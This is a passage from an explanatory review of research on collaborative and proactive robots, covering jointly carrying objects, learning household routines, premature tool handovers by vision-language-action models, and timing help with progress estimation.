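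The planner alone accounted for 56 of the 68 joules of work that PROACT saved, and the transformer accounted for the other 12. Each accounted for about half of the time saved. With only six participants and no reported statistical tests, PROACT's advantage over the planner alone is less certain than the benefit of planning, although PROACT required the least work and time both when the robot went ahead of the person and when it followed.

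In both failures, the robot's suction cups lost their grip on the container, once with the planner and once with PROACT. Yang and Mavrogiannis saw the container oscillate beforehand and suspect that the soft cups produced false force readings, which the filter's delay turned into a back-and-forth motion. Both predictive controllers take the object's motion into account, so they may have continued the wobble. The yielding robot makes no predictions from the object's motion, so it can't reinforce a wobble this way.

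The container weighed only 3.75 kg, so one person could easily have carried it alone, and both partners had hold of it from the start. The humanoid in *COACT* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) does more of the job, taking hold of an object, lifting and carrying it with a person, then putting it down and letting go. It succeeded in 77% of 120 trials with seven objects, and the researchers also demonstrated it with loads of up to 10 kg. PROACT succeeded much more often, but it did not have to pick anything up.

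### Whether less force is better

Yang and Mavrogiannis did not ask the participants what they thought of the robot, though an older experiment gives some reason to do so. In *Human-robot planar co-manipulation of extended objects*, Mielke, Townsend and colleagues (2024) also used a neural network trained on human pairs to predict an object's motion. They had 16 students each move a 10 kg board with a robot, and compared the network with a controller that responded to force.

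If a person pushes one end of a long board sideways, the robot at the other end measures a twist, which doesn't immediately show whether the person wants to shift the board or turn it. The network avoided this problem by using only the board's motion. When the pair moved the board sideways, the twisting force between them varied much less than with the force-based controller, and the trips took about as long.

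Yet the students rated the network lower for using a good amount of force, 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.4. Mielke and colleagues think people rely on force to communicate with a partner, so a robot that exerts too little may be harder to understand. The evidence is weak, because this was the only significant difference among 12 questions and could easily be due to chance. Still, a fall in interaction work doesn't by itself show that people would rather carry things with PROACT.

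### How to move and where to go

In every PROACT trial, the robot received the route in advance and predicted only how the pair would move along it. A person who wanted to pass an obstacle on the other side would have to keep pushing, because each new prediction would follow the planned route. At PROACT's average speed of 0.52 metres per second, just stopping the robot would take 13 newtons, about as much as people used on average to move the yielding robot. The trials didn't test such a change of route, since everyone had the same route to follow.

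In the 2025 study, a person and a slow wheeled robot carried a light stick past a single obstacle, and the robot estimated whether they would pass it on the left or the right. The estimate began at 50% for each side and changed with the angle the stick had swept around the obstacle. After 36 degrees to the right, for example, the position alone gave the right side a probability of 70%. The robot combined this probability with both partners' velocities using Bayes' rule. It then chose movements that made progress, kept clear of the obstacle and reduced uncertainty about which side they would take.

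The robot swung wide early, so it was clear which side the pair would take before they reached the obstacle. With 24 participants, 98.6% of the trips succeeded. The same planner without its uncertainty term succeeded on 88.9%, because it often headed straight for the goal and then tried to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from the person. A neural network that predicted the stick's path from human demonstrations succeeded on only 51.4%, and participants called it "unpredictable" and "indecisive".

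That network had to work out the route as well as the motion, whereas PROACT's transformer only has to predict the motion, so some of PROACT's success may come from having an easier problem. Yang and Mavrogiannis plan to connect PROACT to a system that can negotiate with the person about what to do.

### Learning from a correction

A push changes PROACT's movement but not its route or its model of how people carry things. If the robot takes a corner too fast on every trip, the person has to hold it back every time.

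Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that a robot should treat a push as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup too high above a table and the person pushes it down. With ordinary yielding control, the arm rises again as soon as the person lets go. Their robot instead estimates the path the person was trying to produce and compares that path's features, such as height above the table, with those of the planned path. It uses the difference to adjust the weights in its reward function, then replans the rest of the movement.

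Ten people tried the learning robot and the robot that only yielded on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower and steering it around a laptop. They spent less time correcting the learning robot and used less force. They rated its understanding of what they wanted 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot. They did not find it more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". The researchers had told participants which path to aim for, so the study shows that people could teach the robot an assigned preference, but not that the robot could discover people's own preferences.

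A robot that learns from pushes can also learn something the person didn't mean. Someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the robot may conclude that they want it tilted. Losey and colleagues reduced this problem by having the robot change only the weight of the feature that the push affected most. In a simulation with clumsy corrections, the simulated person had to intervene at 3.6 time steps on average instead of 5.2. With real people, changing one weight at a time worked better when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, changing all the weights taught the robot the height more accurately but made the angle worse.

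The same ambiguity would arise in carrying. A backward pull could mean the robot is moving too fast, it is going the wrong way, or the person has stumbled. Slowing down is a reasonable response to all three, so PROACT doesn't need to identify the cause. A robot would need to identify it before using the pull to change its behavior on the next trip.

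## Home robots that learn a person's daily routine

The partners in the carrying trials agreed on a destination before they set off. A robot that sets out breakfast before anyone enters the kitchen has to infer what the person wants. But it may have watched weeks of earlier mornings, which can help it predict this one because people repeat a lot of what they do at home.

Two systems from 2026 learn a routine by watching, without anyone giving them a goal. GAP, by Patel and Chernova, covers the whole day and learns from a record of which objects moved where. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a university in South Korea, built the other, a robot that watches a desk through cameras and keeps written notes on when to help. They describe it in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*.

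### Predicting which object moves next

*Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) reduced the problem to predicting how objects move. If a robot can predict that the mug will go from the cupboard to the coffee maker in the next half hour, it can move the mug without working out what the person is doing. The training data, called HOMER, came from simulated households with crowdsourced routines.

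*Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) presents SLaTe-PRO, a program that also uses labels for the person's activity and a memory of the day so far. Someone who had breakfast two hours ago, for example, is unlikely to have it again. The program learned from 60 days in each of three simulated households and predicted object moves on ten new days. It scored 0.57 on F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of predicted moves that happened) with recall (the share of actual moves that the program predicted). The 2022 method scored 0.43.

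The F1 score depended heavily on how regular a habit was. In one household, toothbrushing times varied by only about five minutes, and the F1 score for the toothpaste was 0.97. For objects that people used at irregular times, it was 0.43. For some choices, such as cereal or oatmeal, nothing beforehand indicated which one a person would pick, so even a perfect model could only guess.

SLaTe-PRO can therefore ask questions such as "will you have cereal for breakfast today?" It asked a question for about 18% of its predictions, which raised F1 to 0.49 for the irregular objects and 0.60 overall. The simulated person always answered correctly, and the score did not penalize interruptions. The researchers also acted out a morning with a real robot and a user who usually had an apple and coffee. When the user wanted cereal, the robot's help failed unless it asked first.

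*STREAK* (Bartoli, Doğan and Leite, 2024) presents a predictor that keeps learning as a person's habits change. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines a small predictor with a language model, and uses the language model only when the predictor is uncertain.

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK predict each move separately, whereas GAP groups moves by goal.

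### One breakfast with GAP

Patel and Chernova give an example log in which a person eats cereal with coffee one morning and oatmeal with juice the next. On the third morning, a bowl is moved from the cupboard to the table at 08:10.

By then, a language model has divided the earlier days into episodes and named each one's goal. It reuses a name if it can, but it may merge two goals or rename one, so "cereal for breakfast" might become "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" after the second morning. GAP makes its own list of goals, whereas the kitchen robots that looked for critical decision points needed a list of recipes from their designers.

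For each goal, GAP builds a task graph. Each node represents one move, such as milk to the table, and stores how long after the start of breakfast that move usually happens. The links show how likely one move is to follow another. GAP estimates these probabilities by counting, but adds half an observation to each option so that no option has a probability of zero. If the only options were cereal and oatmeal, and the person had chosen cereal once and oatmeal never, the probabilities would be 75% and 25% instead of 100% and 0%.

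When the bowl reaches the table, GAP infers the current goal with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large collection of specific guesses. GAP keeps 1,000 guesses, each recording which goals the person has started, up to three at once, and the last step completed in each. Moving the bowl might be part of one of these goals, the start of a new one, or unrelated to any goal. Since 08:10 is a normal time for breakfast, GAP gives more weight to the guesses in which breakfast has just begun. When too few guesses carry most of the weight, GAP replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.

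To predict further ahead, GAP uses a transformer, the type of network that PROACT used to predict motion. The transformer predicts the person's next goal and when it will start, to the nearest ten minutes, from the sequence of goals so far. GAP can then put out the bowl before the person comes into the kitchen, or fetch a headset for computer work while they are still eating.

The planner takes possible moves from both predictions. It rules out moves that come too early in the sequence, such as taking the bowl to the sink before it has been on the table. It also accounts for how soon the person will need the object and how often they have accepted the same move before. At a 10% confidence level, both cereal and oatmeal could qualify, so the robot might put out both. Milk is a safer choice because the person used it on both earlier mornings.

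Suppose the robot brings the cereal and the person puts it back. The planner becomes less willing to repeat the move that day and lowers its estimate of how often the person accepts it. The particle filter also reduces the weight of the guesses that had counted the cereal as done, multiplying it by

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + p)

where p is the probability of that step in the task graph. If p is 50%, these guesses keep only 0.2% of their weight, so a single rejection can almost eliminate them.

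GAP also learns how early to act. At first it allows a move up to 30 minutes ahead of time. Each success extends the limit for that move by 1.7 minutes, and each placement that the person reverses or overrides shortens it by 3.3 minutes. The two changes balance when one placement in three fails. This seems a high failure rate to aim for, because in a household that rarely objects, the robot will act earlier and earlier, up to two hours ahead.

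### Why recorded days flatter a robot

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK were originally tested offline. The program received a recorded day up to 08:10, predicted the next moves and earned credit for each one that happened. Its predictions had no effect on the record it received at 08:20. A real robot that wrongly put the bowl in the sink at 08:10 would have to work from that changed situation, which might never have occurred in its training data.

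Patel and Chernova show mathematically how such errors can build up, assuming that each mistake makes the next one more likely by a fixed amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot starts with an error rate of 10% and each mistake adds one percentage point. It would get everything wrong after 90 mistakes, which would take about 235 actions on average. An offline test would still measure an error rate of 10%. The assumption is pessimistic, because the error rate never falls, even if the person tidies up or the robot learns from the mistake. But the example shows why a robot with a low offline error rate may still be unsafe to leave running.

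Correct help also changes what the person does next. In Patel and Chernova's example, a busy person always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. A robot takes over the toast and hash browns, which gives the person time to make a vegetable omelet instead of scrambled eggs. The robot learned from mornings without omelets, so it isn't prepared to help with one. An offline test can't detect this problem, because the person in the recorded data makes scrambled eggs whether or not the robot helps.

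### A simulated person who responds

To measure these effects, Patel and Chernova ran a closed-loop evaluation in three simulated households from HOMER+, an extended version of HOMER with more variety within each household. They simulated two kinds of user. The scripted user follows the recorded day, but skips anything the robot has already done and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them. The adapting user is a language model that can accept the robot's move, undo it or take the object straight to where it will be needed. For example, if the robot leaves the cereal bowl on the counter, the adapting user might decide to eat there.

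The main measures count the person's actions. In another invented example, a recorded day has 100 actions. With the robot's help, the person skips 30 of them, does 60 as usual and has to fetch 10 objects from the wrong place. They also make 8 extra moves to put back objects that the robot should have left alone. The net saving is 30 − 8 = 22 actions, or 22%, and the share of corrected actions is 10%. The F1 score is 0.43, counting the 30 skipped actions as successes, the 18 corrections and extra moves as mistakes, and the 60 unchanged actions as missed opportunities.

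| | F1 offline | F1, adapting user | Net actions saved, adapting user | Actions corrected, adapting user | Net actions saved, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Language model alone | – | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% |
| GAP | – | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% |
| Oracle | – | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% |

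STREAK had the best offline score, but with the adapting user it created about 160 extra actions for every 100 in the original day, even though the researchers had limited it to two moves per ten-minute step to control its behavior. All the programs retrained every five days on a record that included their own moves and the person's responses, so a program could learn from the disorder it had caused. Leaving the rejected moves out of the training data made the problem worse, perhaps because the data then looked even less like the home the robot was working in.

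The oracle is a program that is given the person's upcoming actions and acts one step ahead. It saves only 44.4% of actions because a robot can't stay ahead when the person makes several moves in quick succession. Even the oracle's F1 of 0.617 is lower than the offline scores of both older programs, so part of their drop must come from the stricter closed-loop scoring. SLaTe-PRO achieved about a third of the oracle's F1, and GAP a little under two thirds.

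GAP's benefit also looks smaller once the effort of correcting it is counted. For every 100 actions, GAP saved 17.7, but the person had to correct 11.7. If each correction takes about as much extra effort as one and a half actions, perhaps because the person has to look for the bowl, the robot saves no effort overall. Patel and Chernova report the two figures separately because the effort of a correction varies between people and tasks.

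About a quarter of GAP's moves with the adapting user prepared for a goal the user had not yet started. These moves were right 53% of the time, compared with 62% for moves that helped with the current goal. GAP could therefore avoid some mistakes by waiting for the user to begin, but then it would not have breakfast ready when they arrived.

### How far to trust the simulation

The results depend on how the simulated person reacts. With the scripted user, STREAK saved 20.3% of actions, more than SLaTe-PRO. STREAK performed badly with the adapting user because that user kept undoing its moves. It is unknown whether a real person would put back as many objects, since they might ignore the mess for a while or switch the robot off.

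The adapting user was also unusually reasonable because it was instructed to minimize its own effort and to undo a move only if the move would do harm or the person had no foreseeable use for the object. Real people may put a bowl back because they don't want a robot touching it. The simulated person also couldn't adopt new goals, so the experiment never tested the omelet case.

The same language model, gpt-4o-mini, simulated the adapting user and named the goals for GAP, which might have given GAP an advantage. But it also made the predictions for the method that used only a language model, and that method performed worst. The more serious limitation is that the comparison used three simulated households and no real people. The results are good evidence that offline scores can mislead, but much weaker evidence that GAP would save real people 17.7% of their work.

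### A memory written in words

The KAIST system, Procedural Assistance Memory (PAM), covers a much smaller part of the day. A person sits down at a desk with an empty bowl, eats cereal with milk, works on a laptop, wipes their mouth and leaves. The robot arm can do six jobs, such as bringing the milk, putting away the bowl and throwing out the used wipe.

Once a second, a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, processes the memory and five frames from the past eight seconds, then selects a job or does nothing. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, carries out any job selected.

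The memory divides the routine into phases: preparing the meal, eating, working, cleaning up and leaving. Each phase has rules that link a trigger to an action, and a list of events that mark the start of the next phase. For example, if the person pours cereal while preparing the meal, the robot brings the milk. Picking up a spoon marks the start of eating.

Lee and colleagues compared this with a plain list of rules. One rule ended up being to bring milk when the person was holding the bowl. The person also held the bowl while eating, so the program kept choosing to bring milk after the person had already poured it. The model with phases linked milk to preparing the meal, so it correctly did nothing while the person was eating.

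At the end of each day, the vision-language model reviews 200 frames of video, a summary of what happened and any feedback from the person. It then rewrites the memory, which takes about a minute and requires no retraining. To deal with one of the problems of closed-loop help, the model is instructed to trigger each rule on something the person will do anyway, such as sitting down. Reaching for the cereal would be a poor trigger, because the person no longer has to do it once the robot starts bringing the cereal.

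The instructions also push the robot towards doing more. They tell the model to "err on the side of MORE rules, not fewer". If the person does a job that the memory already covers, the model should assume that the trigger was too narrow and add another one. After the person put the cereal straight back into storage one morning, the model added "finishes pouring cereal" as a trigger for the robot to put it away. Someone who prefers to put away their own cereal would therefore get a robot that tries to do it sooner. The person's feedback takes priority over the model's judgment, so they could stop this, but only by complaining.

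### Five mornings at a desk

Lee and colleagues recorded one person doing the routine on five days, for about four minutes each time. They took one frame per second and labeled each of the 1,146 frames with the job the robot should do at that moment, or with "no action". They scored the model's choices against these labels.

The delay before the model first chose the right job fell from about 5 seconds on the first day, when it had no memory, to about 1 second on the fifth. The average F1 over the six jobs rose from about 0.20 to 0.59. On the last day, the plain list of rules scored about 0.37, and the same model without a memory scored about 0.25.

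The memory helped most when the robot couldn't tell what the person wanted from the scene alone. On the fifth day, F1 for bringing the milk was 0.75 with the memory and 0.01 without it. For throwing away the used wipe, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68, since the robot could infer the task from seeing a dirty wipe on a desk.

The memory also led to more false alarms. On the first day, the model correctly did nothing in 90% of the frames labeled "no action", but by the fifth day this had fallen to 74%. It therefore chose an unnecessary job in about 31 of the 118 frames when the robot should have stayed still, compared with about 18 for the model without a memory. The shorter delay and the false alarms are partly due to the same change, because a model that acts more readily will usually choose the right job sooner but will also act more often when it shouldn't. Some errors occurred when the person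 briefly touched an object without using it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the robot should often ask the person in such cases, which their system can't do.

All these figures come from recorded video, so they have the weakness that Patel and Chernova identified. The person in the recording could not react to the robot's help, for example by pushing away an unwanted milk bottle or changing the routine because the milk had arrived early. The test also covered only one person and a routine the researchers had planned in advance.

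The researchers tested the arm separately, with ten attempts at each job. It succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts, compared with 23 for a single model that both decided what to do and controlled the arm. But it delivered the milk in only 3 of 10 attempts. The memory improved decisions most for this job, so much of that benefit would be lost in practice until the arm handles the bottle better.

### When the routine changes

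Lee and colleagues also tested how a memory built on the cereal routine adapted to a new one, in which the person took vitamins with water, then drank a can of Coke while working. On the first day, the old memory did worse than no memory, an example of the negative transfer that the assembly researchers looked for. After one nightly update, it did about as well as a memory built from scratch on the new routine. When the researchers reversed the order of the routines, the memory didn't catch up until the third day. Without updates, the old memory remained worse than no memory in both directions.

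The system recovers quickly, but there is little evidence that knowing one routine helps it learn another. If it had learned something general about the person, such as that they like a clear desk, the old memory should have given it a head start. Instead, the updated memory only caught up with a newly created one. Because the rules refer to particular objects and events, they are easy to revise but hard to apply to a different routine.

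### When the scene is enough

Robots can sometimes help without knowing anyone's habits. In *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had a robot compare pictures of a table before and after each human action and infer a useful next step. When Lee and colleagues tested this approach on the desk routine, the robot hardly ever acted and never chose to bring the milk.

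Proactive help worked much better on tasks with an obvious next step. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026), Liu, Su and colleagues had a robot complete sums with number blocks, sort fruit and vegetables, and move a potato to a cutting board when someone brought out a peeler. The robot responded appropriately in 95% of 120 cases, sometimes after asking the person to choose between objects. In 60 other cases where no action would have helped, it correctly waited only 77% of the time.

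A robot can be fairly sure what someone will do with a peeler and a potato, but it can't tell from a mug on a desk whether that person wants coffee or tea. It can learn this only by asking or by remembering what the person drank on earlier days.

### What the robot has to record

A robot needs some record of earlier days to remember them. GAP's log contains only times, objects and places, with no pictures or sound, but it is still revealing. On one example day, the person gets out the toothpaste at 06:20, a wine glass and a chessboard at 19:30, and a guitar at 20:40. A few months of these entries would show how often someone drinks and when they probably have company. Predictions of when a person will leave for work could also reveal when their home will be empty.

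GAP's log contains no pictures, but keeping one in a real home may still require cameras. In the simulation, the software gives GAP the location of every object. In a real home, something has to detect each move, and the robot that Patel and colleagues used to demonstrate SLaTe-PRO did this by building a map of the home from camera images. GAP also sends its log to gpt-4o-mini, a commercial model that runs on OpenAI's computers. This exposed no one's private data because the households were simulated, but in a real home GAP would send the family's routine to OpenAI every day unless the designers switched to a model that runs locally.

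PAM observes the person more directly, using two fixed cameras to film them at the desk. Lee and colleagues ran their vision-language model themselves, so a similar system could keep the video in the home if the household had a powerful enough computer. Extending PAM beyond the desk would be harder. If the nightly review still used 200 frames, a 16-hour day would leave almost five minutes between frames, and the system could miss a whole breakfast. It would have to review far more frames or decide during the day which moments to save.

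Systems also differ in how long they need to keep recordings. GAP retrains on all past data every five days, so its log keeps growing. PAM condenses each day into about a page of text, after which a household could delete the video. People could also read that text and remove a rule they didn't like, which is difficult to do with a neural network's weights. The text can still be sensitive, for example if it notes when someone takes their medicine.

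The before-and-after method sends even less to the language model, only two still pictures per action instead of continuous video. Liu and colleagues chose these pictures because they are clearer evidence than frames of a moving hand. But the robot's own camera has to keep running to notice when an action starts and ends.

Patel and Chernova point out that relatives, caregivers and doctors may want different things from a home robot than the person it helps, and they describe choosing between these wishes as an ethical problem. The same conflict could arise over the robot's log of the person's routine. A daughter might want to check whether her father has been eating breakfast when he would rather keep that private. The log would also include guests and housemates, perhaps without their consent.

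Patel and Chernova cite user studies in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by observation to one that needed constant instructions. This is a reason to build such robots, but people who prefer not to give instructions haven't necessarily agreed to a permanent record of their day. For some habits, a robot may not need that record. It can ask which cereal a person wants, which takes a few seconds to answer, and delete the answer after breakfast.

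## Robots that start helping too early

A robot can correctly predict what someone needs next and still bring it at the wrong moment. A worker tightening a bolt with both hands can't take a screwdriver yet, and a robot arm holding one out may block their view.

Lee and colleagues' desk robot uses one model to decide when to help and a separate vision-language-action model to carry out the task. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single vision-language-action model could do both during a joint assembly. It could, but it sometimes handed over a tool before the person had reached for it. The researchers traced these early handovers to how such models learn from recordings.

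### Learning to help from demonstrations

Xu and colleagues took π0.5, a model with general training in handling objects, and trained it further on 100 demonstrations of people working with a robot arm. The model learned to produce the arm's next movements from camera images and the arm's current position. It has no list of goals, belief or reward function for the person. If the arm in the demonstrations fetches a screwdriver whenever someone starts on one side of a small chair, the model learns to fetch a screwdriver when the camera images show someone starting on that side. It acts as if it had predicted the person's next action, although no part of it outputs such a prediction.

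In one task, the person chose a block and the robot had to fetch and place a matching one. In another, the robot fetched screwdrivers and bolts for a miniature chair. π0.5 completed every attempt at both tasks with people who were not in the training data. A model without the general training did well with the blocks but completed only half of the chair on average, and committed to a wrong action about six times per attempt.

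Handing things over was harder to learn than picking them up. On the longest task, assembling a radio, π0.5 made no errors in handling objects after 20 demonstrations, but it needed up to 60 to hand them over reliably. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model's general training included many objects but no people receiving them.

This approach saves the designer a lot of work but gives them no probability to compare with a threshold before the robot moves. *Robotic Assistant* (An, Yang and Katzschmann, 2025) adds an output for intent to a similar model, which makes part of the prediction explicit. Xu and colleagues chose tasks in which a single observation was enough to infer what the person needed, so their results don't show whether such a model could learn a personal preference that only becomes clear over several steps.

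### Why the arm moves too soon

The model outputs a block of 16 future steps at a time, each lasting a tenth of a second in the training data. The robot executes some of them, discards the rest, takes new pictures and generates another block. The number of steps it executes is called the execution horizon.

Researchers introduced blocks of steps partly to stop robots from freezing. Pictures taken during a pause look much the same, and the right action in nearly all of them is to stay still, so a program that chooses one step at a time may stay still forever. If the program outputs blocks instead, it can learn to wait for eight steps and then move.

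This works when the robot can decide how long to pause, but in a handover that depends on the person. Here is an invented example of a block from a demonstration:

| Steps | Time | What happens in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0–0.7 s | The person is working and the arm waits |
| 8–10 | 0.7–1.0 s | The person holds out a hand, but the arm has not yet responded |
| 11–16 | 1.0–1.6 s | The arm moves toward the hand |

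During training, the model has to produce the whole 16-step block from the observation at its start, when the person is still working. Nothing in that observation shows that the person will hold out a hand 0.7 seconds later. The model learns that similar observations usually lead to 16 steps of waiting, but sometimes to ten steps of waiting and six of handing over. When it later works with a new person, it will occasionally produce a block that ends in a handover, even if that person is far from ready. Xu and colleagues call this "action leakage", because movements from the handover leak into the waiting period.

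Suppose the robot produces this block while the person is still busy. With an execution horizon of 4, the robot waits for four steps and then takes new pictures. The person is still working, so the next block will probably be more waiting. With a horizon of 12, the robot waits for ten steps and then moves its arm toward the person for two. The demonstrations contain little waiting at that position, so the next block may well continue the handover. Xu and colleagues call a complete premature handover a "false commitment".

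A short horizon makes false starts less likely but can't rule them out, since the handover may begin early in a block. It also makes the arm jerkier, because each new block may differ slightly from the last. More demonstrations of waiting also reduce false starts, but some blocks will still include the switch from waiting to handing over.

A simulation supports this explanation. The arm had to wait for a light to come on and then grab a blue block. The light came on at a random time, so the model could not predict it from earlier images. After training on 200 episodes, π0.5 still reached for the block when the researchers left the light off, and it could not have been misreading a person's behavior because there was no person in the scene.

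Giving the model a memory might solve only part of the problem. *IntentVLA* uses recent images to handle similar observations that led to different blocks in the training data. These images could show which stage of the task the person has reached, but they can't show a signal the person hasn't given yet.

### Holding the arm back

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy that works while the robot is running and doesn't require retraining. A program first finds the places where the arm usually waited in the demonstrations. It then draws a boundary around each one, based on how spread out the arm's recorded positions were.

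When the arm is inside one of these areas, the model generates 16 candidate blocks instead of one. The program gives each block a score r between 0 and 1 and favors the higher scores:

new probability of a block ∝ original probability × e^(λ × r)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and λ sets the strength of the effect. The researchers used λ = 2. A block scores highly if the arm is already close to the waiting point, ends the block close to it and doesn't drift further away.

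Suppose, using invented numbers, the model would produce a waiting block 80% of the time and a premature handover 20% of the time. If the waiting block scores 0.9 and the handover scores 0, their new weights are 0.8 × e^1.8 = 4.84 and 0.2 × e^0 = 0.20, so the probability of the handover falls from 20% to 4%. The program applies this preference repeatedly while the model generates the candidates, and the robot then uses the highest-scoring one.

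Small errors could still carry the arm slowly out of the area, so the program also pulls each planned position back toward the waiting point:

new position = (1 − w) × planned position + w × waiting point

If w is 0.9, a planned position 2 cm from the waiting point moves to 2 mm from it. The pull is strong when the arm is near the waiting point and at least one candidate stays there. It disappears when every candidate leaves the area, as should happen once the person holds out a hand.

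The remedy therefore depends on a model that responds reliably to the person's signal. If each of the 16 candidates independently had a 10% chance of staying put after the signal, at least one would stay put 81% of the time, and the program would then hold the arm back. Xu and colleagues warn that a badly chosen setting for the pull can keep the arm from ever leaving. They had also tried encouraging the robot to move slowly, but this caused problems when it had to handle objects slowly and carefully.

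### Five minutes beside an idle person

To test the remedy, the researchers had the robot hold an object, such as a screwdriver, beside a person who sat still with their hands on the table. The robot was supposed to wait for the full five minutes. The researchers ran each version eight times and measured how far the arm traveled in total and how often it completed an unwanted handover.

| Steps executed per block | Distance traveled, no remedy | Distance traveled, with remedy | False commitments, no remedy | False commitments, with remedy |
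|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 m | 0.49 m | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 1.29 m | 0.23 m | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 2.20 m | 0.24 m | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 2.06 m | 0.07 m | 2.8 | 0.0 |

The remedy clearly kept the arm stiller, but almost all the evidence that it prevented complete handovers comes from the version that executed all 16 steps. With 12 steps, the averages correspond to about two false commitments in 40 minutes without the remedy and one with it, too few to show a difference.

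An idle partner was probably an easy test, though, because Xu and colleagues noticed more false starts when the person moved. In preliminary trials with the radio, the 12-step version without the remedy handed things over too early. Those trials are closer to normal use, since a person who is working moves constantly, but the researchers don't give a count for them.

Both parts of the remedy were necessary. With a horizon of 16, using only the pull left an average of 1.5 false commitments, and using only the preference for the waiting blocks left 0.4. The arm also traveled further with only the pull than with no remedy, perhaps because it kept setting off and coming back.

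### Smoother help, more bumps

Sixteen people aged 19 to 55 then assembled the radio with two versions of the robot. One executed 4 steps of each block without the remedy, and the other executed 12 with it. Everyone finished the assembly with both versions, and neither version made a false commitment.

People finished significantly faster with the 12-step version. It had fewer failures that forced an experimenter to reset the arm, but more mistakes that it could correct itself, such as a grasp it had to repeat. The 4-step version took longer to commit to helping, even when the person was ready. Eleven of the 16 participants preferred the 12-step version, often because it seemed smoother and faster, while the other five found the 4-step version more accurate.

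The 12-step version also bumped into people's hands more often during handovers, eight times among the 16 participants compared with once. Most were light touches, nobody was hurt, and no one mentioned them as a source of discomfort in the interviews. Most of the bumps happened when someone held their hand higher than the people in the demonstrations had, near the edge of the camera's view.

A long horizon makes such bumps more likely because the robot takes longer to detect where the hand has moved. At the speed of the demonstrations, 12 steps last 1.2 seconds, long enough for a hand moving at 20 cm per second to cover 24 cm. In 4 steps, or 0.4 seconds, the hand covers 8 cm. The robot in the study ran faster than the demonstrations, so the real intervals were shorter. The remedy can't prevent these bumps because it works only near the waiting points, and the bumps happen at the other end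 of the movement.

Whether the faster version is better therefore depends on what the robot is holding. Eight light touches may be acceptable in exchange for quicker help with a plastic radio part, but not with a sharp tool, and any robot would also have to stay within limits on contact force. The robot might avoid much of the trade-off by executing long blocks while its arm is fetching something and short ones as the arm approaches a hand. Xu and colleagues suggest variable horizons for future work.

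The study can't show how much the remedy contributed, because the two versions also differed in their horizon. The researchers left out a 12-step version without the remedy to keep each session under an hour. Most likely, the longer horizon made the robot faster and the remedy made that horizon usable.

Both versions were far from ready for use in a workshop. Each failed about once per assembly, and participants rated both below average on a standard usability scale. Questionnaire scores, including those for trust, did not differ significantly between the two versions.

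### Waiting until the person has finished

A robot can also avoid false starts by waiting to plan until the person has completed an action, as in the before-and-after method that Liu and colleagues used on a tabletop. When the same system instead queried its model for a plan every one or two seconds, the share of appropriate responses fell from 95% to about 30%. The pictures often showed an action in progress, so the plan was out of date by the time the robot could carry it out.

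The disadvantage is that help comes late. After the person finished, the system typically took about nine seconds to choose a response, and then the arm still had to move. That delay may be acceptable for tidying a table, but a worker waiting for a screwdriver would probably get it themselves.

### Estimating when the person will finish

De Lazzari, Terreran and colleagues (2025), in *PACE*, tried to have the robot arrive just as the person finished. In their experiment, a person assembled an IKEA chair while a robot arm sorted cubes. The robot had to stop sorting three times, once to help carry a side of the chair and twice to hand over an Allen key. The order of the steps was fixed, so the robot only had to predict when the person would need it.

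A motion-tracking system recorded the position of the person's right hand ten times a second. PACE compares the hand's path so far with a recording of the same action and finds the point in the recording that matches best. It can stretch or compress time to allow for people who work faster or slower. If the best match is 60% of the way through the recording, PACE estimates that the action is 60% complete.

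Comparing exact positions worked badly for tightening screws, because people hold their hands in different places and make movements of different sizes. PACE therefore compares the shape of the movement over a short window. On the training data, the typical error for this action fell from 41 percentage points with an older matching method to about 8 with PACE.

After sorting each cube, the robot has to decide whether to sort another or go and help. De Lazzari and colleagues trained it in a simulation based on recordings of five people. They penalized every second that the robot or the person waited, and weighted the person's waiting three times as heavily because they estimated that running a robot costs about a third as much as human labor.

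In the experiment, sorting a cube took about 8 seconds on average, and getting the second Allen key ready took about 9. Each second late counts three times as much as each second early. Suppose the person will finish in 12 seconds. If the robot starts getting the key now, it will be ready 3 seconds early, for a penalty of 3. If it sorts another cube first, it will be 5 seconds late, for a penalty of 15, so it should start now. If the person needs 16 seconds, starting now has a penalty of 7 and sorting another cube first has a penalty of only 3. The two penalties are equal when the person needs 15 seconds.

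PACE learns when to go based on the estimated progress and the time since the action began, without explicitly calculating the remaining time. *Real-time human progress estimation with online dynamic time warping for collaborative robotics* (2025), by the same group, describes two ways to calculate it. Suppose tightening the screws takes 40 seconds on average, and someone is 40% done after 20 seconds. They need another 24 seconds if they do the rest at the average pace, or 30 if they keep to their own. The second estimate adapts to the person but is unreliable early on. After 4 seconds, mistaking 10% progress for 5% would double the predicted total from 40 to 80 seconds. The group therefore proposes starting with the average pace and switching to the person's own pace later.

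Twelve people built the chair twice with each of three versions of the robot. The first came only when they pressed a button. The second used the current action and how long that action had been going on, but not the estimate of progress. The third was the full PACE system.

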